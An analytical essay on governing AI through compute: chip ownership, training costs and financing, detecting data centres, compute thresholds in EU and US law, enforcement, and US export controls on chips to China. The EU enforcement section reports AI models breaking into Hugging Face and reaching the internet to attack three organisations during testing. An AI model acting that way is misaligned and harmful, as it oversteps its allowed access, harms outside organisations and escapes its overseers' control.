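Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than any other company, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, and their share has been falling. That estimate omits smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling is large enough to close much of the gap. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that the combined share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta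 and Oracle rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found a different split, with 75 per cent of computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. They added up the capacity of about 500 large systems by the country each was in as of early 2025, but their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Epoch AI started from chip sales and assigned the chips to their owners, so it counts an American company's data centre abroad as American. By either method, the United States has at least five times as much computing power as China.

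Governments own little of this computing power. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 per cent. A state that wants to control large training runs must therefore work mostly through private owners.

Many of these owners do not build frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic build them but own very few of the chips they use. The table gives the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five leading American developers.

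| Developer | Computing power used in December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

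The five probably used less than half of the AI computing power in operation at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest had uses such as running smaller developers' models and choosing what people see on social media. OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole, so development may become more concentrated.

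For a government trying to prevent a particular training run, the number of chips outside the largest owners' hands matters more than the percentage. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of around 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. The 29 per cent that the five largest owners did not hold would make almost 300 clusters of 16,000, each able to repeat the Llama 3.1-405B run in about ten weeks. Concentrated ownership therefore does little to stop somebody from training a model at the level of 2024.

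A training run at the current frontier would be much harder to do with the remaining chips. Repeating the GPT-6 Astra run in ten weeks would take about 390,000 H100s. Chinese companies together owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for two such runs at once if they used the chips for nothing else. But they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, so a run of that size would be possible for China but would seriously cut into that other work.

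### What a frontier model costs

The Llama run also gives a rough idea of cost. Suppose that an H100 works at the same speed as before and rents for $2 an hour:

3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 9.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 26.4 million chip-hours

26.4 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $53 million

The $2 rental price is an assumption, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Renting the chips for ten weeks still costs about a tenth as much as buying them. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra gives about $1.3 billion. OpenAI probably paid less than that for the computation, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

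These sums cover one successful run, which is a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Before the main run, researchers train many smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data. Some large runs fail or produce a model that the developer decides not to release. The developer also pays for post-training, data and staff. Epoch AI cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

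OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing power in 2025, using roughly half of its capacity for research and development and half to serve customers. Half of that spending, $8 billion, would pay for about 150 training runs the size of Llama's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's computing bill would reach $50 billion in 2026. Catching up costs much less than leading, because a company that copies a published design can skip many of the experiments.

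The cost of data centres has grown just as fast. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, contained about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had roughly doubled every year since 2019. By November 2026 the largest site by power could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon built the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), of which $30 billion is computer hardware. On that basis New Carlisle would cost about $46 billion, and a site that Microsoft plans to finish in Wisconsin in 2028 about $100 billion.

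Data centres in China get less computing capacity from the same amount of power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Horinger has 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, by the comparison in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

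### Where the money comes from

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend more than $720 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Including SpaceX brings the total to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). In the third quarter, all five companies except Microsoft spent more on such investments than their businesses brought in.

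A younger company can raise similar sums if a richer one stands behind it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected to the plan. The largest part is $34.5 billion that investors agreed to lend to a company created only for this deal, which buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which earns money from TPU sales, will cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. The investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 per cent on the unprotected part, which is also repaid last.

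Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing power. That seems right for a company with Anthropic's prospects, but the deal also made Anthropic more dependent on a few large firms. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and has promised to cover part of the rent on Anthropic's new data centres, while competing with it to build the best model.

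Lenders may become less willing to finance AI. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread. If credit became scarce, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their chips, would probably suffer more than Google, and fewer companies might remain at the frontier. But a crash would also leave unused chips for others to rent cheaply.

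Money is a poor chokepoint because a developer can replace one lender with another, and a rival state can pay for its own programme.

### Expertise

Barnett thinks so few researchers can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret project without anybody noticing. Employers also act as if these researchers are rare. Epoch AI recounts that when Meta set out to catch up with the leading developers in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to them.

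A few people with a good idea can also achieve a lot with ordinary resources. Sastry and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed no more data or computing power than earlier work had used. Google published the design in 2017, and by 2023 all eight of its inventors had left Google, most of them to found companies. Expertise spreads through publications and people who change jobs, so a government cannot stop it at the border as it can a shipment of chips.

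AI systems now do part of the research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 per cent. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

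Using AI for research makes expertise less scarce, but mainly for those who can afford to run the models. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If the trend continues, developers will replace some scarce experts with computing power, which governments can count more easily.

Barnett sees a danger in the same development, because limits on what human researchers may work on would achieve little if AI systems could do the work instead. A model that can do AI research might also find cheaper training methods just by running, without a large training run that the authorities could detect.

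### How many developers there are

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models available to the public in December 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for about 88 per cent of American businesses' use of language models through APIs. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and so has an interest in making the concentration sound alarming. A large market share does not make a provider indispensable, because many customers could switch to a slightly weaker model.

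At least three more developers are within about a year of the leaders. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best public closed models on benchmark scores, and Amazon's Ergo about six months. Elon Musk said in November that his company's Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok's next version would overtake that model within two or three months. Meta has enough computing power to belong in this group. Several other Chinese developers probably belong there too, since most of the leading open-weight models in mid-2026 were Chinese. The total is probably closer to ten than to six.

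The group of ten is small, but it includes companies in two rival states. Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, yet one of them, Moonshot AI, came within months of the best public models. The full American lead is longer, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Even so, owning most of the world's AI chips seems to have given American companies a head start rather than a monopoly.

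## Why chips can be counted, and the laws that apply by size

Officials have to know where chips are and how many there are before they can withhold them or attach conditions to their use. That part of premise 3 is well supported for large data centres. But the main AI laws apply based on the number of operations in a training run or the developer's revenue, not the number of chips. Regulators depend largely on the developer's own figures for the number of operations.

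### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. A thing is detectable if outsiders can notice that somebody has it or is using it, excludable if its holder can reliably keep others from using it, and quantifiable if people can measure how much there is. The fourth property, supply chain concentration, means few companies make compute.

They rate compute high on all four. Each type of chip has a published speed and memory size, so an inspector who counts the chips can work out their combined capacity. Only one customer can use a chip at a time, and an owner who discovers an intruder on the network can shut the intruder out.

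The table gives their ratings for five inputs and outputs of AI development. They did not rate money, so the money column reflects how openly companies listed on the stock market publish their spending, and how easily a developer such as Anthropic has found new lenders.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | People | Trained models (weights) | Money (not in their ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
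| **Detectable** | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| **Excludable** | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Quantifiable** | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| **Concentrated supply** | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

Data and algorithms score badly mainly because people can copy them at almost no cost. The United States tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Researchers are easier to notice, but measures such as citation counts favour older researchers and some fields over others. Trained models score high on concentration and medium on excludability, though the excludability score assumes that the developer keeps the weights private.

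These ratings are judgements, and the top mark for the excludability of compute looks too high, because chips are smuggled and are easy to rent in another country. Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute will become harder to detect if developers learn to spread one training run over many data centres.

### What a government can do with the count

Sastry and colleagues think compute can strengthen three capacities, visibility, allocation and enforcement, and they list possible policies for each. For visibility, a government could require cloud companies, which rent out chips over the internet, to report customers who use a lot of compute, or several governments could keep a register of AI chips. For allocation, a government could give chips to projects that defend against misuse of AI, or slow the whole field by limiting the supply of chips. For enforcement, it could have manufacturers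 limit the speed of connections between chips, so that nobody can join too many into one machine, or it could make it impossible to start very large runs without several parties' approval.

The visibility policies are the closest to being usable, while enforcement built into the chips is further off. Cloud companies' billing records already show the type of chip, the hours of use and the network layout, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. President Biden's order of October 2023 also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s by Epoch AI's measure of peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any such scheme can miss a job that a customer splits between several cloud companies, because none of them sees the whole job.

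Most safety law concerns finished products and how people use them, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for governments to control the inputs to AI. They argue that regulators would never find every copy of a model in use, and that a single use could do enormous harm, as when somebody uses a model to design a pathogen and then shares the design. Governments already treat some other dangers this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, covers the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

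### Finding a large data centre

A simple calculation shows why a large cluster is hard to hide. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 per cent for the other computing equipment in the building, then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses at peak. For 100,000 chips:

1.275 kW × 1.14 ≈ 1.45 kW per chip

100,000 × 1.45 kW = 145 MW for the computers

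145 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 175 to 200 MW for the whole site

The site would use as much electricity as 175,000 to 200,000 American homes, based on Epoch AI's figure of about a million homes per 1,000 MW. It would need an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and a lot of cooling equipment, a combination that warehouses and factories do not have. In the United States, the owner would normally also need an air-quality permit because diesel generators pollute, and many local governments put these permits online.

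Epoch AI's analysts find data centres through news reports, permits or satellite images, then count the cooling units and estimate how much heat the units can remove. From that they work out how much power the computers draw and roughly how many chips there are. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the building's cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies about 212 MW.

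Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It once put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Even so, on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI's public database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI is a research group and did this with commercial images and public documents, so a government with its own satellites and the power to demand records could surely do better.

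Satellite images also help to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares commercial announcements with the activity visible at one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and finds discrepancies. It also cites an objection from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that such images reveal little about the number, type or power use of a site's chips. Epoch AI's results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power, but they were right about the type of chip, which analysts often have to infer from the owner's recent purchases.

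### What images and power records leave out

A satellite image cannot show what the computers are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says such images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, though infrared images can show whether a site is running. Who uses a site is often secret too. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, but calls the suggestion that Google DeepMind uses them "speculative".

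Electricity records have a similar limitation. A data centre draws a high, steady load, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that climate simulations and other scientific computing could also cause false alarms, and that nobody has published an estimate of how common these would be.

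Software that monitors power use, network traffic and how heavily the chips are used inside a data centre has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, in tests on data from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power draw might also help to distinguish developing a model from running one. These methods need the operator's cooperation, and nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. They also don't show whether a model in training will be dangerous, because training a better programming assistant looks much like training a model that is better at hacking, and the same model may do both.

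Small sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten calculated how the outward signs of a data centre diminish as it shrinks, using a round figure of 1 kW per chip. The last column of the table adds the time each site would need to perform 10²⁵ FLOP if every chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second. The European Union's strictest rules for AI models begin at training runs of that size.

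| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 9–10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this limit rests on a single study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. If the limit is about right, frontier training needs sites large enough to detect, since a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take 10,000 H100s more than seven years. But a site right at the limit could pass the European threshold in a month.

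An owner who hides a site deliberately might conceal more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate the upper limit by tracing chips from the factory. Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a named company, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unexplained after a more thorough search. That would be enough for a frontier training run, though somebody would have to gather a large share of the missing chips in one place and supply hundreds of megawatts of power without being noticed. They expect tracking new chips to keep working as long as few companies make them. Existing chips whose location nobody recorded become harder to find with every year that passes without a register.

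### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra legal duties. The developer can tell in advance whether a run will cross it, since the total depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Anyone who knows how many chips a developer has can calculate the largest training run it could have done in a given time. At 400 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second each, 100,000 H100s can perform at most about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ten weeks.

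Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers should notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it, and may argue that their model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

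California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including any compute the developer later uses to modify the model. President Biden's order had used the same threshold. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for renting an H100, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. A medium-sized company or a well-funded university could afford the smaller run, but comparatively few organisations could afford the larger one.

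The EU threshold dates from 2023 and now covers models well behind the frontier. Llama 3.1-405B exceeded it almost fourfold in 2024, and GPT-6 Astra exceeded it by a factor of 94. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but it had not committed to an update. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, that increase would offset about 17 months of growth.

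Verification is the other weak point. The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking them, according to the same paper. Lying would be a serious risk for a large American company with auditors, employees who might talk and a reputation to protect, but much less of a risk for a secretive developer in a country that does not cooperate.

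### Does training compute measure risk?

The case for counting operations starts from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. In a 2020 study whose results Sastry and colleagues reproduce, a language model's error in predicting text was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, so ten times as much compute cut the error by about 11 per cent. Later work found curves of a different shape, but performance still improved strongly with scale. These laws describe average error, and particular skills can appear suddenly, so nobody can use them to predict how much compute a model will need before it can hack into a bank.

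The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised thresholds mainly because of this uncertainty in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to the summary in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable and that risk does not always rise with compute. Better methods can give a small new model the abilities of a large old one, and much also depends on how people use a model after training. If Hooker is right, a fixed threshold will burden some large harmless models and miss some small dangerous ones. AlphaFold 2 is very capable in its own field, although its training took less than a hundredth of the compute set by the European threshold.

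Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had answered much of this a few weeks earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and opposed using it alone to decide what a developer must do, but they defended it as a first filter. A regulator cannot test every model for dangerous abilities, or test any model before it exists. Training compute is easy to measure, known early, and correlated with capability well enough to help identify which models deserve a closer look. Testing can then show which of those models need restrictions.

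On this reading, the two sides are closer than they seem. The European rule is already a filter of the kind Heim and Koessler describe, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold. If the threshold is too low, the main consequence is some unnecessary paperwork. Hooker's objection is stronger against proposals to ban training above a fixed amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that include such a ban, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This thousandfold range suggests that nobody knows how much compute makes a model too dangerous to train.

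### Compute spent after training

A second difficulty arises when a developer or user spends more computation on running a model. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem so that a program can pick out one that works. Both can make it more capable, and neither adds anything to its training compute. Suppose that somebody has Llama 3.1-405B make 10,000 attempts at a problem, each a thousand tokens long:

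10,000 × 8.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about one five-millionth of the computation used to train the model. At $2 per chip-hour it would cost around $11, if the chips worked as efficiently as they do in training. Ansari gives a hypothetical case in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses repeated attempts and longer reasoning to match one trained with 10²⁶. The smaller model would be under both the European and the Californian thresholds. Extra attempts help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as writing code that runs or finding a way into a computer system.

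None of the EU, US and British threshold rules that Ansari examined imposes duties based on the computation used to run a model, known as inference. Regulators could try to count it, because cloud companies and developers already bill customers for it. But inference is harder to count than training, because a training run is one long job for one identifiable customer, while inference consists of many small requests, many of them sent automatically by other programs. Inspecting those requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a capable state that was running the model itself.

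### Regulating the company

American states have partly avoided these problems by looking at the developer as well as the model. Under California's SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP counts as a frontier developer. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires frontier developers to report serious incidents within 15 days.

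New York and Illinois have followed with laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue test, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers above it must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them $1 million. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, also used the $500 million figure, according to a news report on ArcaMax. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

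Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They proposed that frontier rules be triggered mainly by a feature of the developer, such as its spending on AI research, instead of a feature of each model. Developers change their models constantly, so rules about models invite disputes over what counts as a new one. Some of the danger also arises before a model has any customers. Sastry and colleagues point out that a model used only within the company that developed it may have easier access to private code, including its own weights. Bank regulators similarly supervise a bank's overall risk management instead of approving each loan.

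Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, and using more computation at inference does not change whether a company is covered. But revenue measures commercial success, so a laboratory that is funded by investors or gives its models away could train a frontier model while earning less than $500 million, and a government project may have no revenue at all. Spending on AI research would be a better test in such cases, though accountants would have to agree on what to include. With either test, the regulator would overlook a small group with an unusually efficient method, which is acceptable only if dangerous capabilities require large organisations.

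### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, get access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). In serious cases it can ask for a model to be withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that access for testing can extend to source code. The Commission prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues.

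The first big test concerns two incidents unrelated to any threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

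The companies' lawyers have an obvious defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as the open question in October, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Since so few companies build such models, the Commission could easily identify which ones to question. But it learned of the break-ins after the developers disclosed them, and counting chips or operations would not have revealed them. The AI Office now has a secure channel for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*,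 and their reports may reveal more about such events than satellite images could.

### Bills before the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious federal bills on frontier AI that were pending in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the Great American AI Act, none would override stronger state laws.

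The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version, which provides for independent audits of large developers. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both bills leave testing to independent organisations.

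The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies use them internally. It would also allow the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into building frontier models. Officials could use chip counts to enforce a limit on inputs, but they would have to rely on tests to enforce a limit on capabilities.

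Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but they see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will be about eleven times bigger by then.

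## Chip export controls as a test of withholding

Under premise 3, governments can withhold chips as well as count them. The largest test of this is the American attempt, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Chinese developers have far less computing power than their American rivals, and the controls are probably one reason. But smugglers seem to have taken hundreds of thousands of chips into China, Chinese companies rent more chips abroad, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the best public American ones.

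### What the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. An exporter needs a licence from BIS to send a restricted chip to China. The rules still apply to chips after they are exported, so a foreign company that resells them must also comply. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

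The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies its peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the limit of 4,800. Under the first version of the rules, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections than the A100 and H100 but did AI arithmetic just as fast. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which ended sales of both, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20. The table combines Epoch AI's dates with the chips' published speeds.

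| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | Freely until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Freely from February 2024 to April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Above the January 2026 limits |

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the United States required licences for them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States lifted that restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of them.

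In January 2026 BIS went further and agreed to consider licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory, is within both limits. An exporter must certify that the total TPP it ships to China and Macau is less than half of what it ships to American customers, and that the sales will not delay any American order, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

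The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calculated that this cap would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice the expected output of Chinese factories for the year. CNAS (2026) also judged the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". China could end up buying fewer chips than the cap allows, since its government could turn them away as it did the H20.

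The United States could have kept refusing to sell both chips, but export controls cost the companies that obey them sales. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts Nvidia's loss at $8 billion of sales in a single quarter. American software companies also complained that the encryption rules of the 1990s cost them sales. A government's power to withhold chips therefore depends partly on how long it is willing to resist pressure from its own exporters.

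### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

For four years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent one in another country without breaking American law. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and that Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwells through a Japanese provider.

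Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that at most about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent, and customers from every country compete for them.

BIS could have put conditions on chip exports to foreign data centres, but for years it did not. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the scheme. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance to keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips from the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to BTW Media's *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole*. Chinese companies could still rent chips, although the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to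 extend the controls to rented computing.

BIS acted before that bill became law. On 16 November 2026 it filed an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it, and the rule came into force three days later. According to the press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, and the rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments.

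Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The location of the data centre does not matter. In terms of H100s, the limit is:

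12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At the sustained speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, and nearly a century to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be about seven times the export rule's limit. A customer cannot get around the limit by spreading a large training run over several smaller sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

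The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centres that already supply Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about whether past arrangements were legal are contestable.

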